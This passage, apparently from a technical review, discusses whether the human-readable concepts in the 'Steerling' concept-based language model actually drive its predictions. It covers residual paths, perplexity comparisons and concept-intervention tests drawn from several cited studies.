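Five hundred concepts are still far too many for a reader. In the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, most people wanted no more than 32 in an explanation. Barbiero and colleagues could reduce the number to 16 without retraining Steerling, but its predictions got worse, and they do not recommend using it that way.

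### Whether the concepts do the work

A forum post titled *Steerling-8B* objects that training on concept labels could make a model look interpretable even if the concepts have no effect on its decisions. This worry applies whenever a model is trained on the same signal that people use to inspect it. Steerling is trained to activate the concept "hooked beak" in passages with that label. It could learn to do this reliably while using something else to choose its words, as the bird models with large residuals did.

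Ismail and colleagues answer that the model computes every prediction from concept values and vectors, so each concept's contribution is exact and anyone can change it. For the version without a residual, this answers much of the objection, because a concept with no effect on the output would have a contribution of zero, which the explanation would show. This still would not establish that the labelled concepts matter more than the discovered ones.

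The answer is weaker for the released model. The contributions still add up exactly, and changing one concept while holding the other two parts fixed changes the score by the predicted amount. However, any vector can be split into arbitrary pieces and a remainder that add up exactly. Randomly dropping the residual during training gives the concepts a larger role than an arbitrary split would, but it does not separate the known concepts from the discovered ones.

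Barbiero and colleagues provide some evidence from much smaller models, which they trained on simple children's stories with 623 concepts produced by the Atlas method. They compared the models' perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model has to choose between. A model that could use only the named concepts had more than ten times the perplexity of an ordinary language model. A model built like Steerling had a perplexity much closer to the ordinary model's, so its unnamed parts must have supplied a great deal of the information.

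Intervening on concepts changed the Steerling-like model's predictions less, on average, than those of the three other concept models tested. The comparison is uneven, because the interventions changed concept values directly in the other three models but added vectors to early layers in this one. In another test, suppressing a group of concepts in the Steerling-like model reduced the probability of the related words almost to zero, so its concept vectors could clearly affect what it wrote.

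A list of 33,732 concepts covers much more than one of 623, but a vocabulary made mostly of topics still can't describe much of what predicting text involves. For example, knowing that a passage is about parrots makes "beak" more likely but does little to decide whether the next word is "the" or "a". Applying Debot and Marra's test for unnamed paths to the discovered part and the residual together would show how much Steerling depends on those two parts.
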